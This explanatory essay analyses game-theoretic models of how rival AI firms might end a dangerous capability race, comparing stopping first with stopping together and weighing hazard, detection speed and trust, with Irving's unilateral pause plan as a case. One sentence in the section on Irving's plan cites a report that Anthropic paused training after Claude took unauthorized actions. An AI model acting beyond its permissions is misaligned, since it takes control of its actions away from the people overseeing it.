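# Stopping First or Stopping Together: How Rival AI Firms Could End a Race

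## The choice facing rival AI firms

In an AI race, firms compete to develop increasingly capable AI, and each earns more as its own systems improve and less as its rivals' do. Economists have long studied contests of this kind as patent races. An AI race differs in that the work could cause a disaster that ruins every firm, whichever one set it off. The firms then share an interest in ending the race, but each may still refuse to stop.

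At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took a question about whether he would call for a pause that all his rivals were sure to join. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why firms that would all like to stop find it so difficult. In their model, a firm that stops permanently ends all work that advances its AI, but still earns from what it has already built.

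### Two games that are easy to confuse

Suppose two equally advanced firms each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, either to stop for good or to continue for good. The tables below show each firm's expected future profits under the four possible outcomes, as a multiple of its current annual profit. The first number in each cell is for the firm choosing the row, and the second is for its rival. Both tables use Fudenberg and Koh's model and differ only in the risk of disaster, which is a little under half as high in the upper table as in the lower.

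Lower risk, a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stops** | 10, 10 | 1.25, 20 |
| **Firm continues** | 20, 1.25 | 3.33, 3.33 |

Higher risk, a stag hunt or assurance game:

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stops** | 10, 10 | 0.74, 1.67 |
| **Firm continues** | 1.67, 0.74 | 1.18, 1.18 |

At the lower risk, a firm whose rival stops gets 20 by continuing and 10 by stopping. If the rival continues, the firm gets 3.33 by continuing and 1.25 by stopping. Each firm therefore does better by continuing whatever its rival does, so both continue and get 3.33 each, when they could have had 10 each by both stopping. This game has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game with that structure a hundred times in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's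 Dilemma*. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to psychologists.

At the higher risk, a firm no longer gains by continuing when its rival stops. Its payoff is 1.67, compared with 10 if it stops too. If the rival continues, the firm still does better to continue, with a payoff of 1.18 rather than 0.74. It therefore wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. The name "stag hunt" comes from a passage in Rousseau, quoted in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001), in which hunters after a deer must all stay at their posts, but any one of them may run off after a passing hare. The other name, "assurance game", refers to the players' lack of assurance that the others will cooperate. *Assuring* (2010) ranks a player's outcomes in such a game, from best to worst, as joint cooperation, defecting alone, joint defection, and cooperating alone. The payoffs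 in the lower table follow the same order.

A set of plans is an equilibrium if no firm can gain by changing its plan alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both firms continue. The assurance game has two, one in which both stop and one in which both continue. Both firms prefer to stop together, but the payoffs don't guarantee that they will.

The games also part ways over what a firm does once it sees that its rival has stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma it compares 20 with 10 and carries on, so a firm that stops in the hope of an answer has made a present of the market to its competitor. In the assurance game it compares 1.67 with 10 and stops. No gratitude comes into it; following is simply what pays. Reciprocation is rational only in the assurance game, at least where stopping is permanent. (If firms can end a pause, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against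 Catastrophe*, allow, the prospect of renewed racing becomes a threat that can hold a rival back.)

Amodei's remark at Davos fits either table, since stopping together beats racing together in both. Knowing whether he would carry on if everyone else had already stopped would help show which table applies. Hassabis's answer comes closer to addressing this, and Fudenberg and Koh read the exchange as a sign that the firms are in the assurance game.

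Many people assume that the race to build more capable AI is a prisoner's dilemma, not a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes this with a short calculation. Suppose a developer that builds superintelligence alone gains W if the system is safe and loses D if it is not, the probability of the bad outcome is q, and nothing changes if nobody builds. Building alone then beats joint restraint only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, or equivalently if q is below W/(W + D). For the race to be a stag hunt, q must be above 50 percent if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, above 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and above 1 percent if it is ninety-nine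 times as bad.

This condition does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, which counts against a common argument. Fear of a rival's victory explains why a firm continues when its rival continues, as it would in either game, but it gives the firm no reason to continue when its rival has stopped.

### The model

The post treats the race as a single gamble. Fudenberg and Koh model it as unfolding over time, so they can ask when each firm stops and what the other firm knows by then.

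In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms start level and advance at the same speed until they stop. Each earns a flow of profit that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both firms' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, as though disaster struck when the leading firm crossed a hidden threshold. The danger stays the same if only one firm stops and disappears once both have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh treat stopping as irreversible because a firm that wanted to restart would have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure, which may cost too much to be worthwhile.

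In symbols, a firm's profit at any moment is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where each firm's capability grows by one unit per unit of time while it is still developing. The paper leaves the unit of time open, but years are the natural reading. For illustration Fudenberg and Koh set α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. A firm that advances while its rival stands still then sees its profit grow by about 65 percent a year. A firm that stands still while its rival advances loses about 22 percent a year, and if both advance, both grow by about 28 percent. The firms discount future profit at a rate r, here 0.1.

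The remaining quantity is the hazard, λ, the rate at which disaster occurs while the frontier (the capability of the most advanced firm) is moving. Over a short time h, the chance of disaster is about λh, and the chance of racing for t years without disaster is exp(−λt).

The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma if α exceeds λ and in an assurance game if λ exceeds α. If a firm's rival has already stopped, developing for a further short time h permanently raises the firm's profits by a fraction αh but carries a risk λh of losing them all. The gain and the risk apply to the same future profits, so the discount rate doesn't affect the comparison. Neither does β, because the rival is no longer developing. The firm therefore gains by continuing only if α exceeds λ.

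This is a demanding condition. If another year's work would permanently double a firm's profits, and the firm cares only about expected profit, it should accept any risk of ruin during that year below 50%, and it is indifferent at 50%. This calculation leaves out harm to people outside the firm and any value its leaders place on their own lives. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if firms took some of the wider losses into account. The assurance game may therefore be plausible for the people who run a firm even if it is implausible for a firm that only maximises profit.

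### What racing and stopping are worth

All the values in the tables come from one formula. A stream of profit that starts at 1 a year and shrinks forever at a constant rate k is worth 1/k. Discounting adds r to k, the danger of disaster adds λ by reducing expected profit, and the rival's progress adds β, while the firm's own progress subtracts α.

If both firms race for ever, all four apply, and the value per unit of current profit is

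R = 1/(r + λ − α + β).

If one firm stops and the rival never answers, the stopped firm loses its own growth but remains exposed to everything else:

U = 1/(r + λ + β).

If both have stopped, only discounting is left:

J = 1/r.

With λ = 1 and the other figures as above, R is about 1.18, U is about 0.74 and J is 10. The remaining cell of the table, the value of racing for ever beside a stopped rival, is 1/(r + λ − α), or about 1.67. Compared with a joint race, a firm loses about 0.44 years of present profit if it stops and its rival never follows, and gains about 8.8 years if both stop. Much of the argument for taking a chance on stopping depends on the possible gain being so much larger than the possible loss.

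The prisoner's dilemma table results from lowering λ to 0.45 and changing nothing else. In general, stopping together is worth more than racing together when λ exceeds α − β, here 0.25. Below that level the firms would rather both race, which game theorists call deadlock; between 0.25 and 0.5 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 0.5 in an assurance game. (The illustrative figures break one of the paper's own conditions, that r be greater than α − β. It does no harm to these values, since R is finite whenever r + λ exceeds α − β.)

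A hazard of 1 is very high. If time is measured in years, it means a 63 percent chance of disaster within twelve months of racing. Fudenberg and Koh use it to illustrate the model, not as a forecast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) borrows a scenario with a similar hazard from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, development at full speed carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe over 18 months, which is an average hazard of about 0.92 a year. The scenario rests on its makers' judgment, and the paper does not claim to estimate the real risk. The payoffs keep the same order at a lower hazard of λ = 0.6, where R is about 2.2, U is about 1.05 and J is still 10.

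The average also hides how much the hazard rises over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) fits a path to the same scenario on which the hazard climbs from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, or from roughly 0.06 to 14 a year. If α stayed at 0.5, firms on that path would begin in deadlock, pass through a prisoner's dilemma and end deep in an assurance game, without any change in what they care about. Fudenberg and Koh's general model allows for a rising hazard. If λ starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 a year, it overtakes an α of 0.5 after about 2.3 years. The version with a constant λ above α describes the race from that point on. Whether AI firms have reached that point depends on the actual sizes of λ and α, about which the firms may well disagree.

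The case for stopping depends heavily on two assumptions about risk, both of which Fudenberg and Koh relax in an appendix. The first is that only the frontier matters. If each active firm added to the danger, a firm that stopped alone would make itself somewhat safer, and if stopping reduced the hazard by more than α, it would be better off stopping even if its rival did not stop in response. The second is that danger ends when development ends. If the danger instead persisted at the level the frontier had reached, a firm would have to weigh α against how fast further progress raised the hazard. A hazard that was high but not rising with progress would give the firm no reason to stop, because stopping would not lower it. The case for stopping therefore depends on where AI risk comes from as well as how large it is.

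The profit formula also leaves out the cost of development. Real firms spend heavily on training new systems, and a firm that stopped would save that money, so U probably makes stopping alone look somewhat worse than it would be.

### News and trust

The lower table assumes that each firm chooses once and for all whether to stop or continue. A firm that thought its rival equally likely to do either would expect about 5.4 from stopping and 1.4 from continuing, so stopping looks like an easy choice. But real firms can also continue today, watch the rival, and stop once they see that it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh call the value of this plan the "verification value", and it gets closer to J the faster a firm learns that its rival has stopped.

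If news were instant and each firm knew that the other would follow, both firms would stop immediately in every equilibrium. With λ above α, the rival would follow at once, so a firm that stopped would collect J instead of R. The difficulty in this model therefore comes entirely from delay and from doubt about the rival.

When one firm stops, its rival finds out at rate ω, the detection speed. The average delay is therefore 1/ω, which is two years if ω is 0.5 and one month if ω is 12. The rival keeps developing until it finds out, and the hazard continues. With λ = 1, the rival has a one-in-three chance of finding out before a disaster if the average delay is two years, and a 92 percent chance if it is one month. The news is never false, but a firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still developing or has already stopped.

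A firm may doubt that its rival would follow it in stopping, because the rival could be a never-stopper, which goes on developing whatever anyone else does. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "crazy type", following a tradition in economics, though such a firm need not be irrational. A firm that put the hazard at 0.3 when its competitor put it at 1 would believe it was in a prisoner's dilemma and would rationally ignore a stop. Each firm assigns a probability p to its rival being the ordinary kind, which stops when it sees another firm stop. Trust, written ℓ, is the odds p/(1 − p), so a firm that thinks the chance is one in two has trust of 1, and a firm that thinks it is one in ten has trust of about 0.11. The term "trust" comes from Fudenberg and Koh's July 2026 draft; the August version uses "perceived rationality". A firm may detest its rival and still trust it in this sense, if it expects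 the rival to recognise its own interest.

### Three answers to the same problem

One option is for a firm to stop first, without knowing whether its rival will follow. The firm is betting that its rival is not the type that never stops, and that the rival will learn of the stop before a disaster occurs. The value of this bet lies between U and J, and it rises with trust and detection speed. Stopping first is appealing because it requires no agreement, only a stop that the rival can see.

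Firms that want the race to end can instead stop only together, on a common date. Neither firm then spends months exposed while a rival that is also willing to stop waits to learn that the first has stopped. But each may be tempted to let the date pass and stop only once it has proof that the other kept to it. Fast detection strengthens that temptation because it shortens the wait for proof. Faster detection can therefore undo a plan to stop together, even though it helps a firm stop first.

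The third position is to keep racing as long as rivals do. Some supporters believe the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, in which no stop, single or joint, would last. RAND, the American research organisation, modelled the international race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) and judged that incentives would keep favouring acceleration. *The Selfish Moratorium* quotes a similar warning from the American Enterprise Institute, that a moratorium would give China "an enormous advantage", and replies that racing is not always the dominant strategy. But the position can also hold in an assurance game, if the rival seems likely enough never to stop. R is greater than U whenever α is positive, however high the hazard. A firm certain that its rival will never stop therefore loses by stopping alone, even if it expects the race to end in ruin,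 because its own stop would not reduce the danger.

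## The case for stopping first

A firm that stops first seems to make a sacrifice, since its product stops improving while its rival's gets better and the danger remains. The case for stopping first anyway is strongest when the rival can see the stop immediately.

### When firms see a stop at once

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm learns immediately when the other stops, and knows the other will follow its own interest, the race goes no further than the point where the hazard begins to exceed the gain from further development. Their proof uses backward induction, working from the last decision in the race back to the earlier ones.

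In the earlier example of a rising hazard, the hazard overtakes α after about 2.3 years. If only one firm is still developing at that date, it stops, because further work would risk more than it gained. It would also stop at any later date, because the hazard keeps rising.

Two firms, A and B, might instead reach the same date with both still developing and planning to carry on. If A stops, B becomes the lone developer of the last paragraph and stops too, so A keeps its present profit for good and the danger is over. If A carries on, the best it can hope for is that B stands still while A pulls ahead. Even that would leave A worse off than stopping, as it did the lone developer. The actual outcome would be worse still, because B would also advance, reduce A's profits and prolong the danger. A therefore does better to stop, and no plan that continues the race past this date can be an equilibrium.

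The same reasoning applies to any number of firms. When the first of three firms stops, the other two face the two-firm problem just solved, and when the first of four stops, the other three face the three-firm problem.

Visible stops also change a firm's choice in the assurance game. If its rival will continue regardless, the firm's payoff is 1.18 for continuing and 0.74 for stopping. But if its stop leads the rival to stop too, its payoff for stopping is 10.

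A firm can also stop too early. If A stopped after one year on the path above, B would continue for another 1.3 years. By then A's profits would have fallen by about 28 percent and B's would have nearly doubled, and A would have faced the same risk as if it had kept going. With this profit formula, both firms stop at 2.3 years in every equilibrium under perfect observation. Anyone who wants an AI firm to stop now therefore has to argue that the hazard already outweighs the gain, or soon will.

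Stopping early works better if a firm that is already far ahead has little to gain from going further. Fudenberg and Koh also study a contest in which two firms share a market according to how capable their systems are, and a modest lead brings a large share. With one set of their figures, firms that stop together would race for about 4.3 years. If one stops after two years, the other soon has most of the market and little reason to continue, so it stops at about 2.6 years. The chance of finishing the race without a disaster rises from roughly 11 percent to 40 percent. The first firm to stop keeps less than a quarter of the market, but its expected profits are higher than if both had raced for 4.3 years.

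### The wait before a rival follows

Real firms see each other less clearly than this. If news of a stop takes two years on average to reach the rival in the earlier example, where the hazard is a constant 1, the detection speed ω is 0.5.

When the first firm stops, its rival does not yet know and keeps developing. The stopped firm's profit begins to fall by 22 percent a year, and the disaster that prompted the stop remains as likely as before. This continues until either the disaster happens or the rival learns of the stop, and the disaster is twice as likely to come first. If the rival learns first, it does so after eight months on average, much sooner than two years, because most of the longer waits end in disaster. By then, the firm that stopped first earns about 85 percent of what it earned on the day it stopped, and its rival earns about 140 percent. The rival then stops, the danger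 ends, and both firms' profits stay at those levels.

The value of stopping first against a rival that will follow, F, averages over all the moments at which the news might come. While the firm waits, it earns its current profit. News arrives at rate ω, and when it comes, it turns the current profit into a safe and permanent one, worth 1/r times as much. Each unit of current profit therefore brings in 1 + ω/r for as long as the wait lasts. Four things wear that flow away: the arrival of the news, which ends the wait, then discounting, disaster and the rival's progress. So

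F(ω) = (1 + ω/r) / (ω + r + λ + β).

F equals U when ω is zero and rises towards J as news travels faster. At ω = 0.5, F is 6/1.85, or about 3.24, compared with 1.18 for racing for ever. The first firm to stop faces a two-in-three chance of disaster but still does much better than if it raced for ever, because disaster would then be certain.

How slow can the news be before the advantage disappears? Setting F equal to R and solving for ω gives the minimum detection speed,

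ω = rα / (λ − α + β).

In the example, the minimum speed is 0.05 divided by 0.75, or 1/15, which means an average delay of fifteen years. News that slow would reach the rival before a disaster only one time in sixteen, but that is enough because a safe and permanent profit is worth so much more than a few months of racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that below the minimum speed, two firms that would both follow a stop can still race until disaster strikes, because each correctly judges that its own stop would achieve nothing. Above it, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, provided that each is sure the other would follow.

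A higher hazard makes stopping first easier to justify. It reduces the value of racing by more than it reduces the value of stopping, because the hazard lasts forever in a race but only until the news gets through after a stop. Fierce competition has the same effect for the same reason. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the longest tolerable average delay before the news gets through drops from fifteen years to seven. Both are much longer than it would take the world to hear that a leading AI firm had halted its training, though hearing an announcement is not the same as being satisfied that it is true.

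### Betting on the rival

That leaves doubt about what kind of firm the rival is. If it is a never-stopper, the firm that stops first gets U, however fast the news travels. With p the probability that the rival is an ordinary firm, stopping first is at least as good as racing for ever when

p × F + (1 − p) × U ≥ R.

In terms of trust, the odds ℓ, the condition becomes

ℓ ≥ (R − U) / (F − R).

The right-hand side is the first-stop threshold. Its numerator is what a firm loses by stopping if the rival is a never-stopper, and its denominator is what the firm gains if the rival is willing. At ω = 0.5, the loss is 0.44 and the gain is 2.07, so the threshold is odds of about 0.21, or a 17 percent chance that the rival would follow. A firm that sees an 80 percent chance that its rival will ignore the stop would therefore still do better by stopping than by racing to the end.

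This is the strongest number the advocates of stopping first have, but it depends a good deal on the assumptions. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the firm needs a 38 percent chance. If the hazard stays at 1 but the firm discounts the future at 30 percent a year instead of 10, as a company that depends on its investors' patience might, it needs 47 percent. With both changes it needs 90 percent, which is no longer a generous threshold. If the news takes a month instead of two years, that 90 percent falls to about 30 percent.

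So the gamble suits a firm that thinks disaster is likely, can wait for its rewards, and can make its stop known quickly. Nobody has measured these quantities, so it is hard to say how well the gamble suits any existing company. But the calculation shows that stopping first can be worth considering even if the rival probably would not follow, which is a common reason for ruling it out.

### Irving's plan

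The firm in this model stops development permanently. In the autumn of 2026, people who urged AI firms to stop first often meant something less drastic, and part of the argument was about what they were asking for.

The essayist Scott Alexander coined the name SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", to argue against it. Under his definition, quoted in full in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), companies that take the danger seriously have a moral duty to stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. Alexander objects that such a stop comes with no plan for what happens if the race does go on. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defends the moral view. He argues that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should ordinarily stop and tell others to stop, and that anyone who wants to carry on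 needs a very good reason. This argument doesn't depend on others following, or on any threshold being met. It also doesn't settle what a company's managers should do if their competitors are still going in a year's time, which the managers are likely to ask next.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea, and describes a better one. Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist at a new organisation called Resolution, and has worked at several AI companies and at the UK's AI Security Institute. In his version, a leading company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, announces that it has stopped work on capabilities. It may halt only the training of its most advanced models, or it may also halt the small-scale research that feeds into them. The staff concerned keep their jobs and move to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems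 do what people intend, or to products built on the company's existing models. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

The company also writes its own definition of the pause, which Irving counts as one of the plan's chief advantages. A joint pause needs wording that fits several firms, which organise their work differently. A company acting alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, so that it disrupts as little other work as possible. It would say from the outset that it wanted to improve the definition with other companies and governments, and would gradually bring it into line with what they did. OpenAI and Anthropic have already made partial pauses of this kind, each suspending some of its training in 2026 on its own terms, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

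Two features of the plan make stopping first a better bet in the model. The right to resume limits the firm's loss if nobody follows, so it no longer risks its whole future on its rival's type, though the stop also proves less because everyone knows it may end. Moving staff to products should slow the fall in the paused firm's income. If the rival's progress hurt the paused firm half as much as in the example, the firm would need about a 14 percent chance of being followed instead of 17 percent, even for a permanent stop.

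Moving staff to alignment research has value outside the model if the research can succeed, and Irving thinks it can. In an August 2026 debate, which gustaf records in *Transcript* (2026), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superhuman AI to be beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Someone with Yudkowsky's view might want a stop because they think safety work is hopeless, while on Irving's view a pause is worthwhile partly because the paused firm can use the time.

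### Promises and plain pauses

A cautious company could instead promise to pause if its competitors do. It gives up nothing until they agree, so the promise seems always easier to make than a decision to pause alone. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander likewise favors joint pauses, ranking one by everyone first and one among the most safety-minded companies second.

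Irving disputes that the conditional promise is easier. To keep it, a company has to commit to acting on evidence about what other companies are doing and how they would respond, and that evidence is usually ambiguous. A competitor might cancel one large training run but keep its research teams at work, or continue training models that it describes as small. Somebody at the company that made the promise has to decide whether this counts as a pause, and defend the answer to colleagues who would lose by it. Irving says companies don't tend to act on evidence of this kind. A plain pause requires a decision about the company's own projects, and managers make such decisions every week.

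This seems right about how companies work, but it also weakens the case for stopping first, which depends on the rival seeing a stop and acting on it. A rival whose managers cannot bring themselves to act on reasoning about other firms' behaviour is in practice a never-stopper, whatever its interests. If Irving's remark describes most AI companies, then p is lower than their incentives would suggest. His plan also requires a conditional decision, since the company that paused must later judge whether others have followed closely enough for it to stay paused.

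An advocate can reply that an actual pause is better evidence than a conditional promise, which leaves managers to interpret hints about a pause that has not happened yet. Once a competitor has cancelled its training runs, reassigned hundreds of people and stopped releasing better models, managers elsewhere can respond to what it has done by deciding about their own projects, which by Irving's account is the kind of decision they can make. This is probably the best argument for going first instead of negotiating, though it works only if the pause is large enough to leave no doubt. A company can more easily start a narrow pause that it defines to suit itself, but others will have more trouble recognising it.

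### Governments and the public

Rivals are not the only ones who would learn of a stop. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes SURA as advice to people inside AI companies to stop working there at once and explain their concerns to the world's media and governments. Buterin also objects to the plan that Alexander wants to keep available, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can to have time to make it safe before others catch up. He argues that this plan is in practice the same as an openly aggressive race for dominance. Both speed up AI development and rest on the claim that "we are the good guys".

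When a company warns of catastrophe and goes on building, outsiders can reasonably conclude that it doesn't believe the warning or is advertising. A company that gives up revenue and its lead is harder to dismiss. *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, which is labeled as fiction in its title, imagines how the world might react to such a pause. It says the pause would be as if Philip Morris had halted its expansion in 1952, when early research showed much higher rates of lung cancer in heavy smokers. The story isn't evidence of what governments would do, but the comparison shows that a pause would get attention because companies almost never do this.

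In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know the hazard from the start, so neither learns anything about the danger when the other stops, but in reality it might. A rival that puts the hazard at 0.4, below an α of 0.5, would ignore a stop if its estimate stayed the same. If the most advanced company in the field stops and publishes what alarmed it, the rival may raise its estimate to 0.6 and want to stop too. The stop would then help create trust. The effect depends on which company stops and what reasons it gives. If a company has fallen behind or is running out of money, others will suspect that it had to stop anyway and is presenting this as a matter of principle.

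Governments could matter more still, because they can stop a firm that will not stop itself. The formula for F does not depend on why the rival eventually stops. If a public stop led governments to halt even a never-stopper after five years on average, the stop would be worth F(0.2), about 1.94, against 1.18 for racing. The firm would then do better by stopping even if it were certain that its rival would never choose to. This argument requires that the stop itself bring regulation closer. If governments were going to act just as soon anyway, a firm that kept racing would benefit from the same intervention and have a better product, so stopping would have gained it nothing. Mowshowitz argues in his post that people who quit the major AI companies while raising the alarm have an effect, but an entire company stopping would be a larger event than any observed so far.

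### Who goes first

The argument so far compares stopping first with racing forever. A firm in this position also considers that its rival might stop first.

Each firm would much rather its rival stopped first. With an average delay of two years, the firm that stops first gets 3.24, while a rival that keeps developing until the news arrives and then follows gets about 5.45. Both may therefore keep developing, each waiting for the other to stop, which prolongs the hazard they both want to end. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Fudenberg and Koh trace the idea to John Maynard Smith's 1974 work on conflicts between animals. Fudenberg and Jean Tirole later applied similar reasoning to declining industries, where two firms may both lose money for years because each hopes to have the market to itself once the other leaves.

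The AI race differs from the declining industry in what the winner gets. The last firm in a dying market keeps the market. The firm that outlasts its rival in an AI race keeps its freedom to develop alone only until it learns that it has won, because at that point it too wants to stop. Its reward is the ground it gains while the news is on its way, and when news travels fast that reward is roughly

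(α + β) / (rω),

which shrinks in proportion to the delay. If news takes a month, the firm that stops first gets 9.06 and the one that follows gets 9.60, a difference of 0.54. One more month in which both keep racing costs each of them about 0.6. A firm that held out for a whole season in the hope of going second would be paying several times over for the privilege.

For firms that are certain of each other, Fudenberg and Koh use this to limit how long the waiting can last. In the example, if news takes a day on average, the race lasts at most about 16 days on average in any equilibrium, with at most a 4 percent chance of disaster in that time. If news takes a week, the limit is a little over five months. If it takes more than about 19 days, their formula gives no limit, though the race still ends at some point. These are upper limits, and the typical wait may be much shorter. But at a hazard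 of 1, most of the danger falls within the first year or two, so a guarantee that both firms will eventually stop offers little protection if news is slow.

When a firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop, each month in which the rival does not stop makes it look a little more like a never-stopper, so a firm that waits for reassurance will trust its rival less and less. This also limits how likely ordinary firms are to hold out for ever. Suppose that an ordinary firm planned to do so with a probability of one half. However long the silence lasted, its rival's trust could then fall no lower than half its starting level, and if that were still above the first-stop threshold, the rival would do better to stop than to go on waiting. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as a result, the chance of two ordinary firms both holding out for ever is at most the square of the ratio of the threshold to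 starting trust. With a threshold of 0.21 and starting trust of 1, this limit is a little over 4 percent.

Waiting is also pointless if everyone knows which firm will stop first. A firm that expects its rival never to stop first gains nothing by holding out, so its choice is again between 3.24 and 1.18. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can see each other's stops instantly but are unsure of each other's type, the only outcomes with no risk of two willing firms racing to ruin are those in which one leads and the other follows.

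The game doesn't determine which of two identical firms should stop first, but actual firms differ. A firm that puts the hazard at 1 needs a 17 percent chance of being followed to justify stopping first, while one that puts it at 0.6 needs 38 percent. The more frightened firm therefore has the better reason to lead and loses more by waiting. Unfortunately, if it has been warning of disaster for years, its stop will surprise governments and rivals less than a stop by a company that had always sounded confident.

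## The case for stopping only together

If two firms stop on the same day, they don't have to settle who goes first, and each gets J, the full value of a safe and permanent profit, from that day on. In the running example, J is 10 for both firms. If they stop in sequence instead, with an average delay of two years, the first firm gets 3.24 and its follower 5.45, and there is a two-in-three chance that disaster strikes before the news arrives.

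A common stopping date doesn't protect a firm against a rival that never stops. A firm that stops on the agreed date while such a rival continues gets U, about 0.74, the same as if it had stopped alone. Even if no such rival exists, the possibility of one may lead a firm that sincerely wants the race to end to prefer stopping a little later than it said it would.

### Letting the date pass

Suppose firms A and B agree to stop on 1 March. On the last day of February, A considers waiting to verify instead, which means quietly continuing development until it learns that B has stopped.

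If B keeps the date, A becomes the only firm still developing. Its profit grows at rate α, with nothing lost to B, until news of B's stop arrives and A stops too. The reasoning that gave F, the value of stopping first, therefore gives the value of waiting to verify:

W(ω) = (1 + ω/r) / (ω + r + λ − α) = (r + ω) / (r(ω + r + λ − α)).

W differs from F in one term. A firm that has stopped first loses ground at rate β until the news gets through, while a firm that is waiting to verify gains ground at rate α. At ω = 0.5, W is 0.6 divided by 0.11, or about 5.45. A therefore gives up about 4.55 by overrunning, even though it ends up ahead of B if both survive, because disaster may well strike before the news arrives. Fudenberg and Koh call this difference the "lag cost". It simplifies to

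J − W = (λ − α) / (r(ω + r + λ − α)).

If B is a never-stopper, A does better to overrun. No news ever comes, so A races for ever and gets R, about 1.18, when keeping the date would have left it with 0.74. The four possibilities for A are these:

| | B keeps the date | B never stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the date** | J = 10 | U = 0.74 |
| **A waits to verify** | W = 5.45 | R = 1.18 |

A doesn't know which column it is in. With p the probability that B is willing, A should keep the date if

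p × J + (1 − p) × U ≥ p × W + (1 − p) × R,

or, in terms of trust,

ℓ ≥ (R − U) / (J − W).

The right-hand side is the joint-stop threshold. In the example it is 0.44 divided by 4.55, which gives odds of about 0.096, or a 9 percent chance that B is willing. Stopping first at the same detection speed required a 17 percent chance. The possible loss, R − U, is the same in both cases, but a joint stop needs less trust here because a firm has more to gain by keeping the date than by gambling on a delayed response.

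A might also compromise by overrunning for, say, two months and then stopping whether or not it had heard anything. Fudenberg and Koh show that no such compromise beats both of the simpler plans as long as ω is at least β, which in the example means an average delay of four years or less. If B had stopped on the date, A should hear of it, so each month without news makes it more likely that B is a never-stopper. So if A has a reason to overrun by one month, it has a stronger reason to overrun by the next. When news is slower, A learns less from silence, and a short overrun can become the most tempting plan. The threshold then stays at its ω = β value, about a 7 percent chance.

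This argument also holds if the firms agree to stop at a later date. They learn nothing about each other while both are racing towards that date, so the same threshold applies to a date next year. But a later date means a longer period of danger, so a joint stop three months away is worth about 8.3 to each firm, and one a year away just under 5.

The 9 percent depends on the assumptions as much as the 17 percent did. Here are both figures, still with an average delay of two years, under the alternatives that made stopping first look less attractive:

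| | Chance needed to stop first | Chance needed to stop together |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 17% | 9% |
| Discount rate of 30% | 47% | 19% |
| Hazard of 0.6 | 38% | 45% |
| Both changes | 90% | 64% |

Impatience harms a joint stop less than it harms stopping first, because the reward for a joint stop comes immediately. A lower hazard harms a joint stop more, because when the hazard λ is only slightly above α, a firm that keeps developing after its rival has stopped runs a risk barely larger than its gain, so it loses little by waiting for proof. With a hazard of 0.6, stopping together takes more trust than stopping first.

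This suggests a problem for firms that face a rising hazard. If they agree to stop at the earliest date when both would want the race to end, each has the least reason to keep the agreement. An agreement to stop later would be easier to keep, but the firms would have to survive until then.

Fast news also causes trouble. If news takes a month to arrive instead of two years, W rises to 9.60, and A will keep the date only if there is at least a 52 percent chance that B is willing.

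### "We will pause if everyone else does"

In this model, two firms cannot stop jointly if each waits to see the other stop first. A will not act until it has news that B has stopped, and B will not act until it has news that A has, so neither stops. The firms race until disaster and each gets R, even though neither is a never-stopper and either would have followed at once if the other had stopped.

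Fudenberg and Koh use "stopping together" to mean that both firms act on the date, without waiting for proof. Whether firms do this or wait for news matters most at middling levels of trust. Suppose each firm sees a 12 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. That is above the joint-stop threshold, so both could stop on 1 March and neither would want to continue past that date. But it is below the first-stop threshold, so if both are waiting for news, neither gains by stopping first. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the firms' payoffs don't determine which one occurs.

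The pledge "we will pause if everyone else does" can mean two things. It may be an offer to agree on a date, which is a step towards stopping together. Or it may mean that the company will pause once it has watched everyone else do so, which is waiting to verify. If every company means the second, the race continues even if they are all sincere and keep their word. Applying the model to companies' promises is an inference and not something Fudenberg and Koh prove, because companies can talk to each other, explain themselves and change their minds.

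Even the second kind of pledge, a promise to follow, has some use. If B believes A's promise, B has more reason to stop first because it is more confident that A would follow. So the promise helps mainly if another firm is prepared to lead. If both firms make this promise, leading becomes safer for each, but each would still rather follow.

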